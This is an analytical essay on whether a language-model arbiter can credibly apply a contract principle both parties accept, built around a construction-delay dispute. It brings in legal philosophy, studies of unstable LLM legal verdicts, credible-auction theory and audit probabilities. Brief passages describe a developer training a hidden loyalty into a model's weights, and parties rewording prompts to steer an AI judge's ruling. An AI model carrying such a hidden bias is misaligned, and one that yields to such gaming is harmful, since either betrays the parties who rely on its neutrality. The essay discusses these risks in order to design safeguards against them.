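# When an AI arbiter can credibly apply a principle that both sides of a dispute already accept

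## What an arbiter is asked to do

An arbiter is a third party, human or machine, that decides how an agreed principle applies to a dispute. People who sign a contract may need one because they agree on rules before they know what events the rules will have to cover, and each side later tends to interpret the rules in its own favour. Judges and arbitration bodies have recently begun trying large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of an arbiter's job. A model that reasons well may still fail at this job, because the losing side also needs grounds to believe that the ruling came from the agreed principle and not from favouritism towards the winner.

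### Four ways to end a dispute

Only the parties take part in a negotiation. They control what information they exchange, what they conclude about the facts and the law, and how the matter ends, if it does. *Comparing ADR Processes*, a US government guide to settling disputes out of court, puts negotiation at one end of a scale of party control and litigation at the other.

Mediation brings in a third party who can propose a settlement but cannot impose one. A United Nations convention on mediated settlements, which opened for signature in 2019, defines the mediator as a person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Some mediators only guide the conversation, while others also assess the strength of each side's case. A party that distrusts the mediator can reject any proposal, which limits the harm a biased mediator can do.

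In binding arbitration the parties give up that veto. They agree, often in the original contract, that a third party will find the facts, determine the law and decide the outcome, and they keep only limited rights to court review. *A Human in the Loop* (Heep, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) calls arbitration "a creature of contract", since the parties' agreement settles even how they pick the arbitrator, as well as what the arbitrator applies. Under the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template for national statutes from the UN trade-law commission UNCITRAL (1985), the tribunal must decide by the rules of law the parties chose. UNCITRAL explains in a note that the phrase "rules of law" gives them a wider choice than "law" would.

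A court needs no such agreement. The state supplies the judge, and a defendant who never consented still has to obey the judgment. The two procedures are otherwise similar, and a glossary from the Government of British Columbia classes both as "adjudication", in which the parties present proofs and arguments to a neutral third party who has the power to give a binding decision, generally based on objective standards.

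In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the court allowed arbitrators to use AI as an aid but treated delegating the core decision to it as a serious procedural failing. The parties had agreed to be bound by an arbitrator, and nobody had asked them about the tool. Parties who want an AI arbiter therefore have to agree to it beforehand. This applies even to the scheme in the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, where AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it.

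### Late drawings and missing workers

Suppose a builder and an owner have agreed that "whoever causes a delay pays for it". The project ran three weeks late, which cost $60,000. The owner's drawings were late, and the builder was short of workers in the same weeks. Both sides still accept the principle, but each suspects the other of trying to influence the arbiter.

Construction lawyers call this situation concurrent delay. The Society of Construction Law's *SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a set of British guidelines, defines it as two delay events, one at the owner's risk and one at the builder's, that happen at the same time and affect the project at the same time. Each event must be an effective cause of late completion, so it must fall on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. For example, a week's delay to the garden wall does not count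 if the finishing date depended on the roof instead.

The arbiter has three tasks here, and it is easy to run them together.

One of the arbiter's tasks is to find the facts. The arbiter must establish when the drawings were due and when they arrived, how many workers turned up, and whether they could have done anything useful without drawings. The arbiter must also establish whether the late work was on the critical path, how much the three weeks cost, and who bore that cost. The answers come from site diaries, updated schedules and invoices, when those exist. The Society of Construction Law complains that they often do not, and advises the parties to agree at the outset which records to keep and to limit progress and cost records to facts. If the records are not enough, the burden of proof (the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive) may settle the matter.

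But even perfect records would not settle who pays. The agreed sentence has a gap, a question the case raises that the wording does not settle, because it does not say what "caused" means when two causes overlap. Under one test, a failing caused the delay only if the project would have finished on time without it. Neither side caused the delay on that test, because the builder would still have lacked workers if the drawings had come on time, and the workers would still have lacked drawings if they had come. Under another test, a failing caused the delay if it was enough to produce it. Both sides caused the delay on that test, and the arbiter then needs a further rule for dividing the $60,000, perhaps in halves or by degree of fault.

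The Protocol gives an answer that a reader could not get from the agreed sentence. The builder keeps its full extension of time, which frees it from paying the owner damages for those weeks. It recovers its own extra costs only if it can separate those caused by the owner's delay from those caused by its own. So if the $60,000 is the owner's loss from opening late, the owner bears it, and if it is the builder's bill for running the site three weeks longer, the builder will usually bear it. But the Protocol is only guidance, and the contract and the governing law override it. English law does not settle the question either. CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in England* warns that nobody can assume the builder will get extra time for concurrent delay, or that it won't, because the favourable decisions come only from courts of first instance and other judgments suggest the contrary.

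Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an arbiter should fill a gap in a contract by looking to the rest of the contract rather than to its own sense of fairness. The UNCITRAL Model Law lets a tribunal decide on general fairness only with the parties' express authorisation. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well readers could predict a missing term from the rest of a contract by hiding negotiated terms in real contracts. Lay readers recovered the hidden term about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

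This is good evidence that contracts contain more of the bargain than lawyers have assumed, but it is weaker evidence about the builder and the owner. Every contract in the experiment had a right answer, which was the term the experimenters had removed. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks a model what a contested word means assumes both that one correct answer exists and that the model can supply it, and that critics have mostly challenged the second assumption. The masking experiment tests only the second, because its design guarantees that a correct answer exists. Arbel and Hoffman argue that many terms the parties never wrote are probably just as recoverable, but they make an exception for parties who deliberately disagreed. If the builder and the owner foresaw the problem of overlapping causes and left the sentence vague because they could not agree, there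 is no hidden term to find.

The remaining task is application: given the facts, and given a settled reading of the principle, who pays? The US Supreme Court drew the same distinctions in a 2018 bankruptcy case, *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge*, whose text FindLaw reproduces. A judge has to settle on a legal test, find out who did what, when and why, and then decide whether those facts meet the test. In that case a retired surgeon had paid $5,000 for a $2.76 million claim against a bankrupt company, and was romantically involved with one of its officers. The test was whether buyer and seller had dealt with each other as strangers would. One can know all of this and still have a judgment to make. (The bankruptcy judge thought they had.)

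US federal appeals judge Jon O. Newman (2026) says in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* that questions of law and fact stay distinct even when a case combines them, but that applying a broad standard refines it and gives it a particular meaning. So the line between applying a principle and filling its gaps is less clear than the three tasks suggest. An arbiter that says the worker shortage was "the real cause" may seem to be applying the agreed sentence, but it has added the word "real". The losing side can check a finding of fact against the site diary, but it has much less to check that added word against.

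### What can change when the arbiter is a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. A ruling from the model is the continuation of a text that contains the contract, the evidence and a request to decide. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of writing. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) discusses an opinion in which a US judge described this writing as running from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow directions.

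The weights are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them, and they determine the probabilities. Models from different developers have different weights, and *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, describes their different answers as unsurprising. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured this disagreement in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They distilled 500 questions from US appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models from 2024 which of two parties should win each case. Each pair of models named the same winner between 70% and 79% of the time. The cases were chosen to be hard, but easy cases seldom reach an arbiter.

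A version is one set of weights under a product name. Developers replace versions while keeping the name, and some offer an address that always points to the newest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automated graders, used such a "latest" address for one grader, and its main runs did not log which version answered. A separate stability test on the same day did log the version, and it was the same throughout. If the builder and the owner had only one ruling and a product name, they would have no second record to help them identify the version.

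The instructions sent to the model with each case set its role, the question it must answer and the form of the answer. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, putting the question in nine ways for each. For instance, they asked whether the policyholder "is covered", whether he "is not covered", or whether the model disagreed with a statement that he was covered. Slight changes of format could produce quite different conclusions, and the researchers warn that an interested party could exploit this. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how consistent 25 AI judges were when prompts were reworded and when they were repeated unchanged. Rewording lowered consistency on all four tasks tested, but by enough to matter in practice on only two. The average effect may matter little to a distrustful party, since whoever writes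 the question may be able to try several wordings and keep the one that gives the answer they want.

Sampling randomness comes from how the program picks each word. It usually picks at random in proportion to the words' probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance it allows. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely word and so give the same answer to the same question, but in practice it may not. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of their questions 20 times at temperature zero, and the winner changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions for the steadiest model and on 50.4% for the least steady. Possible reasons include rounding differences between servers; *STALE* (2026), a study of AI memory, also lists batching, the processing of several requests together. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis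 in any of them, so the loser would have had no mistake to point to. The models had weighed the same arguments differently on different runs.

Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a fixed version of an AI judge with nothing changed, and 21.2% of its individual verdicts came out differently. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. That is acceptable for a developer comparing products, but the builder has only one case, so no other verdicts can offset a change in his. The study had picked two closely matched contestants, and the instability would probably be lower where one is plainly better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that a specialised grading model's verdicts changed on close calls. On one test set, about 3% of verdicts changed over five passes,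 all of them on items where the model's average probability was within 0.1 of even. A dispute over two overlapping causes of one delay looks like that kind of close call.

Running the model many times and taking the majority verdict would reduce this randomness, but it would not necessarily make the verdict less sensitive to wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that repeated calls and reworded prompts test different kinds of stability, and that a judge can gain one while losing the other. For example, a model could find against the builder in all 20 runs, then find for the builder when the question is reworded.

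### What the loser would need to know

Suppose the arbiter rules that the builder must bear the whole $60,000. The builder already accepts the principle, so repeating it will not help. To accept the result, the builder would presumably need to know which facts the arbiter found and from which records, how it read "caused", and whether that reading came from the contract. The builder would presumably also need to know which model and version produced the ruling, who wrote the instructions, and whether another run would have reached the opposite result. The owner would ask for the same things if the ruling had gone against the owner. Some of this information is easy to supply and some may be impossible to supply. An AI arbiter need not supply all of it to be worth having, if the alternatives do no better.

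The two sides have three alternatives to an AI arbiter. A human arbitrator can hear both sides and give reasons, but neither side can rerun the hearing to see whether a different name would have changed the result. A fair random draw has no decision-maker to influence, but it ignores who caused the delay. A blockchain oracle reports a fact or ruling to a program that then acts on it. The oracle can put the question to a vote among people who hold a digital token, and the program can pay out according to the result.

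## When two parties really share a principle

The builder and the owner share a principle because both have accepted "whoever causes a delay pays for it" as the basis for deciding who pays. But two people can accept the same sentence while agreeing on a great deal or very little, and an arbiter who needs more agreement than they reached will have to supply the rest.

### What the parties may have agreed on

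The weakest form of agreement is on wording alone. People reach it easily because each side can read its own meaning into the words, and AI systems can help them draft the text. In 2025, for example, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then could not agree whether his outfit was one.

The parties may also agree on the clear cases. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a park. He thought the rule plainly forbids a car, but asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word needs a "core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with it, but also has a "penumbra of debatable cases", where somebody has to decide whether it applies. Hart later called this feature of language open texture. For the builder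 and the owner, the core includes a project where the drawings came three weeks late, a full crew stood waiting and nothing else went wrong. If the owner refused to pay even then, it would be hard to believe the owner had ever accepted the principle.

Parties who agree on the clear cases may still disagree about what the rule is for. The American jurist Lon Fuller, replying to Hart, imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe gives no obvious reason to exclude it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises Fuller's view as being that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. The builder might similarly think that the delay rule exists to punish carelessness, and the owner that it exists to compensate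 whoever lost money. They would agree whenever one party's carelessness cost the other money, but they would disagree if flu kept workers off the site, because someone would lose money although nobody had been careless.

Even an agreed purpose does not settle every case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered whether a child's electric toy car breaks the rule against vehicles in the park. The people who made the rule wanted peace and had cars and buses in mind. They never asked whether to give up some of that peace for children's play, so their purpose doesn't determine whether the toy car is allowed. Hart argued that such gaps arise because people cannot foresee all the facts and their aims stay partly undecided until the facts arrive. On his account, whoever rules on the toy car makes the aim more definite rather than discovering what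 it was all along.

Finally, the parties can agree on who decides the unclear cases. This guarantees a ruling but does not determine what it will be. The losing party has agreed to be bound by the arbiter's choice, so it cannot object merely because the arbiter made one.

Whether two parties share a principle depends on the case. They share it deeply enough to decide a case if everything they both accepted beforehand leaves only one possible ruling, or if they agreed who should choose among the rulings that remain. The builder and the owner pass this test when the drawings are late, but may fail it when a crew is also missing.

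### Would a tighter sentence help?

Lawyers distinguish rules, which attach a result to an easily identified fact, from standards, which call for a judgment about the circumstances. Hart's examples of rules include the ban on killing and the requirement to drive on a particular side of the road, while his examples of standards include "due care" and a "fair rate" for an industry to charge. He thought a rule works where very few other facts would change anyone's mind about the result. Where many would, the law uses a standard, and people may learn what it required of them only afterwards, from a court. Some rates are so high or so low that nobody could call them fair, but between those extremes Hart saw no single correct answer, only reasonable compromises.

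"Whoever causes a delay pays for it" works like a standard when causes overlap, even though it is worded like a rule. The parties could instead have agreed that the side that first misses a scheduled date pays $20,000 for each week of delay. If the drawings were due on Monday and the workers on Tuesday, and both were late, the owner would owe the whole $60,000 and the arbiter would have almost nothing to decide. But a one-day difference would then determine who pays the entire sum, a result both sides might have rejected if they had foreseen it. Hart described drafting this way as settling issues "in the dark".

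Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, imagined in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has examples in mind, but he does not mean only those, and he would admit he was wrong about one if a child persuaded him. In Dworkin's terms, the father has given his children the concept of fairness, and his own views about what is fair are one conception of it. The builder and the owner may likewise share the concept of responsibility for a delay but hold rival conceptions of it, one based on who was careless and the other on whose failing made a difference.

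Dworkin argued that one side can have a right to win even in a hard case, and that the judge has to work out which side it is, so he would not have called this a gap. On his view, the builder did accept the best conception of responsibility, whatever it turns out to be. That may be philosophically correct, but it does little to reassure a suspicious builder, who has no way to check whether the arbiter found the best conception or just the owner's.

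Cass Sunstein's article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) suggests that people often do well to leave such questions alone. People who disagree about first principles can still agree on a result and on a modest principle that explains it. They may all want to protect an endangered species, for example, but for different reasons. Sunstein also described the reverse, where people agree on something abstract but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone condemns murder, but people disagree about abortion. An arbiter with a clear case of late drawings need not care why each side accepts the delay clause. But if the two sides' reasons lead to different results, the arbiter has to choose between those reasons, which the parties did not do when they signed.

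### When both sides caused the delay

If the arbiter uses the test of causation under which both sides caused the delay, both must pay toward the same $60,000. The agreed sentence does not give their shares, so the arbiter could rule in several ways.

| Ruling | Builder bears, if the owner lost the $60,000 | Builder bears, if the builder lost it | Principle the arbiter has added |
|---|---|---|---|
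| Split equally | $30,000 | $30,000 | Joint causes share a loss equally |
| Split by fault, with 70% on the owner | $18,000 | $18,000 | Shares follow blame, and an arbiter can measure blame |
| Leave the loss where it fell | $0 | $60,000 | A party that helped cause a loss cannot pass it on |

Even leaving the loss where it fell adds something to the agreed sentence. It costs the builder either nothing or $60,000, depending on which side happened to receive the bills, and nothing in the agreed sentence makes the outcome depend on that. An arbiter could reach the same result by ruling that the claimant has not proved its case, but this relies on a burden of proof, which AI models differ on. The arbiter could also use the other test, under which neither side caused the delay and neither pays the other, but the parties did not choose that test either.

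Any of these rulings could be sensible. The governing law may supply one of them, and parties who chose that law have accepted the addition in advance. This helps less where the law is unsettled, as it is in England on concurrent delay.

### Why the loser might have no complaint

The case for accepting an arbiter's ruling on a shared principle can be put as follows, with P standing for the principle:

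1. The parties share P.
2. P settles the case.
3. The arbiter applies only P.
4. Therefore the losing side has no complaint about the basis of the ruling.

The conclusion is narrow, since the loser may still say that the arbiter got the dates wrong or refused to hear a witness. Within that limit the argument seems sound, because if the builder accepted everything that decided the case, he can object only to what he agreed to.

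The premise most likely to fail is that P settles the case, partly because arbiters see an unusual selection of disputes. When the agreed wording plainly favours one side, the other will often concede without a hearing. Arbel and Hoffman make the same point about litigation, where cases with predictable results tend to settle. Some of the disputes that reach an arbiter are only about facts, and P may settle those once the arbiter has found the facts. Others continue only because the losing side is stubborn. But if both sides accept the same facts and the same wording and still disagree, the wording is probably incomplete.

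Parties who disagree about a contract's wording may still have wanted the same thing. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that most live contract disputes concern terms the parties did agree on, or would have agreed on if they had thought about them, though they call this a guess. If the guess is right, an arbiter can often find an answer that both sides would once have accepted, but it has to look beyond the disputed sentence.

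The argument appears to work only if P means the signed sentence alone in the premise that the parties share it, and something richer in the premise that it settles the case. If P also includes the purpose of the clause, the customs of the trade and an equal division of joint losses, it settles the case, but it is no longer clear that the parties share it, because they signed only the sentence. If P is just the sentence, they do share it, but the arbiter has to fill a gap and so applies more than P. The parties can fix this beforehand by agreeing on a rule for overlapping causes or by naming an arbiter with authority to fill the gap.

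### Can any wording settle a case?

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises the more radical worry that any course of action can apparently be made to fit any rule. A pupil has learned to add 2 and has practised on numbers below 1,000. Asked to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. None of his earlier examples rules this out, and if the teacher explains the rule further, the pupil can misapply the explanation too.

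The same worry applies to contracts. A definition of "caused" would add more words that somebody would have to apply. Hart noted that lawyers' canons of interpretation are themselves general rules and cannot provide for their own interpretation. Arbel and Hoffman quote the contracts scholar David Charny's similar remark that "no text can completely specify its own means of interpretation." If nothing more could be said, P would never settle a case, and the owner could deny responsibility even when the drawings were late and a full crew was waiting.

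Wittgenstein also held that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this by what they call following or breaking the rule in actual cases. People with similar training apply a rule to new cases in similar ways. Hart relied on the same idea when he described plain cases as familiar ones with "general agreement in judgments" about whether a word applies. For example, if a building project is delayed and the only problem was late drawings, everyone on the site will agree that the drawings caused the delay.

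This reply works only for cases the practice covers. Surveyors, site managers and judges don't all handle overlapping causes in the same way. If they did, "caused" would have a settled use there too, even in a contract that never defined it. So whether a principle settles a case is partly a factual question about how the people who use it would apply it to that case, and the parties can gather some evidence on that before they sign.

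### Ruling on twenty invented cases

Suppose a neutral person writes 20 short disputes under the delay principle and states all the facts. Each dispute is between Firm A and Firm B, and neither is recognisably a builder or an owner. They might be a caterer and a venue, or a translator and a publisher. The builder and the owner each rule on all 20 in private, choosing "A pays", "B pays" or "they share" and adding a line of reasons, and then compare answers. Before ruling, both know that a coin toss will later assign them to A or B in each case and that a small payment will depend on the ruling, so neither can gain by favouring a role.

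Suppose the two sides agree on 17 of 20 invented cases. That is 85%, but the sample is small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 64% to 95%, and it assumes the invented cases are a random sample of the disputes that might arise. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. If one side answered "A pays" 18 times and the other 17 times, they would match in about 15 cases even if each had assigned its answers to the cases at random. Whoever writes the cases should therefore vary which firm is at fault.

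It matters more where the mismatches fall. Suppose 14 of the cases have a single cause, six have overlapping causes, and all three mismatches are among the six. The parties then agree on every single-cause case but on only half of the overlapping ones, which are the kind they will dispute.

The written reasons help explain each mismatch. In one, the builder assumed that the venue could have opened without the caterer, which the case did not say. The two sides may agree once the writer adds the missing fact. In another, both sides found that both firms had caused the delay, but one halved the loss and the other left it with whoever had suffered it, so they lack a rule for dividing losses. In the last, the translator took other work after hearing that the publisher's text would be late. One side thought she had caused none of the delay, and the other thought she was as much to blame as the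 publisher. They disagree about what causing a delay means, which would matter a great deal if the builder had sent his workers elsewhere on hearing about the drawings. For the last two mismatches, the parties can write a rule, name someone to decide, or sign anyway, knowing what they have left open.

They should also read the reasons behind the 17 agreements. If one side wrote "A was careless" and the other wrote "A's failing came first", the two sides reached the same result for different reasons, as in Sunstein's examples. They will disagree when the careless firm is not the one that failed first.

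Even if both sides agree on all 20 invented cases, their agreement might not carry over to the real dispute. The invented cases come with their facts settled, unlike real ones. In the real dispute each side knows its role and has $60,000 at stake, and Arbel and Hoffman expect parties to give motivated answers when asked what they meant. A builder who expects to be short of workers could also be lenient about missing workers in every invented case, whichever firm the workers belong to, and the coin toss would not prevent this. The case that reaches an arbiter may also be one that nobody thought to invent, like Hart's toy car.

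### Language models as readers of contracts

A language model is trained on an enormous record of how people use words, so it might seem possible to use one to find out what a shared practice requires. Arbel and Hoffman (2024) proposed something close to this in *Generative Interpretation*. They obtained the actual agreements from well-known contract cases and used models to estimate what words meant in context, measure ambiguity and fill gaps.

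Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, replied that the method's users still need to show that it is reliable and that it measures meaning at all. Small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could reverse the answer. On the second point, they compare the method to finding the temperature of the sun by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. Even a flawless survey would measure only what those people believe.

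The evidence suggested that models of the time were unreliable. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi took five scenarios from the 2024 article and put each to models in 2,000 paraphrases, where the original had used 20. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found the models' answers varied considerably with phrasing. Their own study compared models' judgments with those of 1,338 people on the same insurance disputes and found at best a moderate correlation.

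Another test shows how consistent answers can mislead. A US judge, Kevin Newsom, had asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman put the question ten times to each of two models in March 2025. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten times. A party who consulted only one model would have seen all ten answers fall on the same side, and might have concluded that everybody uses the word that way. Both models are now old and their particular answers matter little, but repeating a question to one model still cannot show that two parties share a meaning.

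Arbel and Hoffman designed their 2026 experiment with hidden contract terms to meet the objection about measurement. In further checks, the models' accuracy fell from 88% to 68% when they saw only the contract's title, and to 60% when the researchers rewrote each contract to favour the other side. The researchers estimate from these results that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and a third from the particular wording.

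The models also struggled with unusual terms in a larger set of 119 recent contracts. They recovered 98% of the hidden terms in promissory notes but 61% in indemnification provisions, which parties tend to negotiate individually. All six models missed the hidden term in the same five contracts, each of which seems to have reversed a usual arrangement, and they mostly chose the same wrong answers. A panel of models could therefore be unanimously wrong in the very cases where a party had bargained for something unusual. Lawyers can make the same mistake. In a dispute over surplus bottles, they found the hidden term 37.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for lay readers, and Hoffman explains in *Contract MadLibs* that many of the lawyers had chosen what they took to be the industry default.

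If the builder and the owner gave such a model their contract, it would probably describe what parties like them usually agree to. That is useful if both meant to follow the usual practice, but if they shared only the wording, the usual practice is another addition to what they agreed.

They could accept the addition in advance. Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties name the model that will fill any gaps in their contract and specify how it will be questioned. Both sides could then run the draft through the model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. They could also give it the 20 invented cases and see how it decides the three on which they disagreed.

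If both sides see the model's answer on overlapping causes and leave the text alone because they are content with it, Arbel and Hoffman treat their silence as endorsement, and the agreement now covers the gap. But one side may dislike the answer and say nothing because raising it could make the deal fall through. An outsider can't tell these two silences apart, so Arbel and Hoffman would let courts examine the drafting record to find out which one occurred. If the builder signed after seeing the answer, he would have a weaker complaint than if he had seen only the sentence, and some would say he had consented to the answer. He could still say that he never agreed to split the loss that way and had only hoped the question would not come up.

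## What makes a ruling credible to the side that loses

A builder may accept how a model filled the gap in his contract and still suspect that the owner influenced the arbiter beforehand. A ruling is credible when a suspicious loser has evidence that the arbiter applied the shared principle rather than favouring the other side. An arbiter can be impartial, or seem impartial, without giving the loser that evidence.

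An arbiter is impartial if its rulings do not depend on anything that the shared principle does not make relevant, such as a party's name or a bribe. It seems impartial if the parties believe that it is. Its impartiality is checkable if a party who doubts it can get evidence that would probably have looked different if the arbiter were biased.

An engineer who plays golf with the owner might decide the case honestly, but the builder would not believe it and could not check. A courteous arbitrator might seem impartial to the builder even if the owner had secretly paid for the arbitrator's favor. A rule that splits every loss in half is impartial and easy to check, but a builder who had done nothing wrong would feel cheated by it.

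### Cheating with an innocent explanation

Economists have a precise account of a similar problem in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. People can safely bid what the item is worth to them, because a lower bid would not reduce the price they pay. But the winner has to take the auctioneer's word for the second-highest bid. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) gives the example of a bidder who offers $100, wins, and is told to pay $99. Somebody else may have bid $99, or the next bid may have been $60 and the auctioneer lied. The paper quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who had charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

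Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who deals with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. She can break the rules without being detected if everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning that he could have seen the same thing with an honest auctioneer and different rivals. An auction is credible if no undetectable way of breaking the rules pays her more than following them, so its credibility does not depend on her honesty.

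A first-price auction meets this test because winners pay their own bids and know what those bids were. An ascending auction with a suitable minimum price also meets it, because an auctioneer who invents rival bids risks driving the real bidder away. Akbarpour and Li proved a trilemma for revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays. Such an auction can have at most two of three properties: it is credible, it needs only one round of sealed bids, and it makes honest bidding the best strategy. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later designs that achieve all three under some assumptions about bidders' valuations. One version relies on a public channel that every bidder can read.

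The builder, like the winning bidder in a second-price auction, has to judge the process from what the person running it tells him. Because "caused" has more than one reasonable reading, an honest arbiter could rule either that the worker shortage was the real cause or that it wasn't, so the builder can't tell from the ruling whether the arbiter was honest. An auctioneer can overcharge the winner only by the difference between the two highest bids, but in a close case an arbiter can award the whole $60,000 to either side without being detected.

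The parties can try to keep the arbiter from profiting by cheating, for example by paying a fixed fee in equal shares and in advance. But an owner who builds something every year can still hint at future work for the arbiter. Bribing a language model would be pointless, but the company that trained it or the person who runs it might have a use for a bribe.

The parties can also try to make a dishonest ruling easier to detect. Akbarpour and Li point out that preventing an auctioneer from cheating would be trivial if bidders announced their bids publicly and at the same time, since everyone could then work out who should win and at what price. Openness helps less in arbitration, where both sides can read every document and still be unable to work out the right ruling. A language model makes arbitration a little more like an auction with public bids. If the parties fix the model, its settings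 and the instructions beforehand, either side can later enter the same documents and check whether the ruling is the same, allowing for some randomness. Whoever runs the model then risks being caught if they substitute a different ruling. But a rerun wouldn't reveal whether somebody cheated earlier, when choosing the model or writing the instructions, because it would just repeat the result.

An arbiter can also favour one side by changing a standard it has kept private. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers a seller who alone knows the lowest price she would accept. She can gain by adjusting the minimum price for the last bidder, so even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible. An arbiter could similarly change the standard of proof, by demanding site diaries from the builder after seeing that he has none and then taking the owner's word about the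 drawings. The parties can prevent this by fixing the burden of proof and the acceptable kinds of record before either side submits anything.

### Buterin's four rules

In *credible neutrality* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. A rule that gives two coins to anyone who adds a block to a blockchain meets this standard, but a rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins because he wrote a lot of code does not. Even if Bob deserves the coins, outsiders cannot easily tell the reward from favouritism.

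Buterin gave four rules for building such mechanisms, and a language model has some trouble meeting each of them. One is "Don't write specific people or specific outcomes into the mechanism". The builder and the owner can read the instructions to confirm that they name nobody, but they cannot check the weights in the same way. A developer could have trained in a hidden loyalty to a particular actor, or the model could have learned to favour a famous firm from its training text without anyone intending it.

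Buterin also asked for "Open source and publicly verifiable execution". If a developer publishes a model's weights, both sides can run the model themselves, whereas with a hosted service they usually have to take the developer's word for what ran. The parties can then test the model, but nobody can read the weights, so publishing them achieves less than Buterin wanted. Openness also lets each side rehearse. A builder with his own copy could try a hundred versions of his statement and submit the one that wins most often. Buterin expected that keeping rules both open and resistant to attack would be particularly challenging.

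"Keep it simple" is the hardest of Buterin's rules for a language model to satisfy. He argued that if a mechanism has fifty parameters that interact in complicated ways, somebody can probably find settings that produce any result they want, which is much harder with one or two. By that reasoning, a model with billions of weights is a terrible choice. But Buterin was worried about people adjusting a mechanism to benefit someone. If the developer finished the model before the dispute arose and has no interest in either party, the number of weights matters less than the number of choices still open to someone with a stake. The parties can settle those choices in the contract, including which model to use, how to word the question and how many runs to count. This answer fails if one of the parties is the developer, or is important enough for the developer to care about.

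The remaining rule is not to change the mechanism too often. Each change gives whoever makes it a new chance to help friends, using current knowledge of what would help them. Parties can keep a copy of published weights for the life of their contract, but the provider of a hosted model decides when to retire it. The drawback of keeping a copy is that a ten-year-old model would decide a dispute in the tenth year.

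Kleros, a blockchain-based dispute service, says it built its court on these four rules. But Buterin warned that a mechanism can be credibly neutral and still terrible. A fair coin toss, for example, follows all four rules but would be a bad arbiter. He also thought that people should sometimes adopt an imperfectly neutral mechanism when no better one exists.

The arbiter has to convince only the builder and the owner, and each can hire an expert to test what nobody can settle by reading. This is easier than the problem Buterin considered, in which a blockchain has to convince a large and varied crowd, including people with little education, and each person has to see that the others are convinced too.

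### How much an audit is worth

Suppose the builder loses. Before the ruling, he thought there was a 30% chance that the arbiter was captured, meaning secretly disposed to favour the owner. A captured arbiter would rule against him 95% of the time, and a fair one 50% of the time, since the case is close.

Of 1,000 such arbiters, 300 would be captured and 700 fair. The captured ones would rule against the builder 285 times and the fair ones 350 times. So 285 of the 635 arbiters who rule against him are captured, and his suspicion that his own arbiter is captured should rise from 30% to about 45%. He learns only a little from losing, because fair arbiters also rule against people.

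Next an independent expert audits the arbiter. Fair arbiters pass this audit 95% of the time and captured ones 10% of the time, whichever way they ruled. If the arbiter passes, the remaining possibilities are 28.5 captured arbiters and 332.5 fair ones, and the builder's suspicion falls to about 8%. The result depends heavily on how many captured arbiters slip through:

| Captured arbiters that pass | Suspicion if the arbiter passes | Suspicion if it fails |
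|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 94% |
| 50% | 30% | 89% |
| 95% | 45% | 45% |

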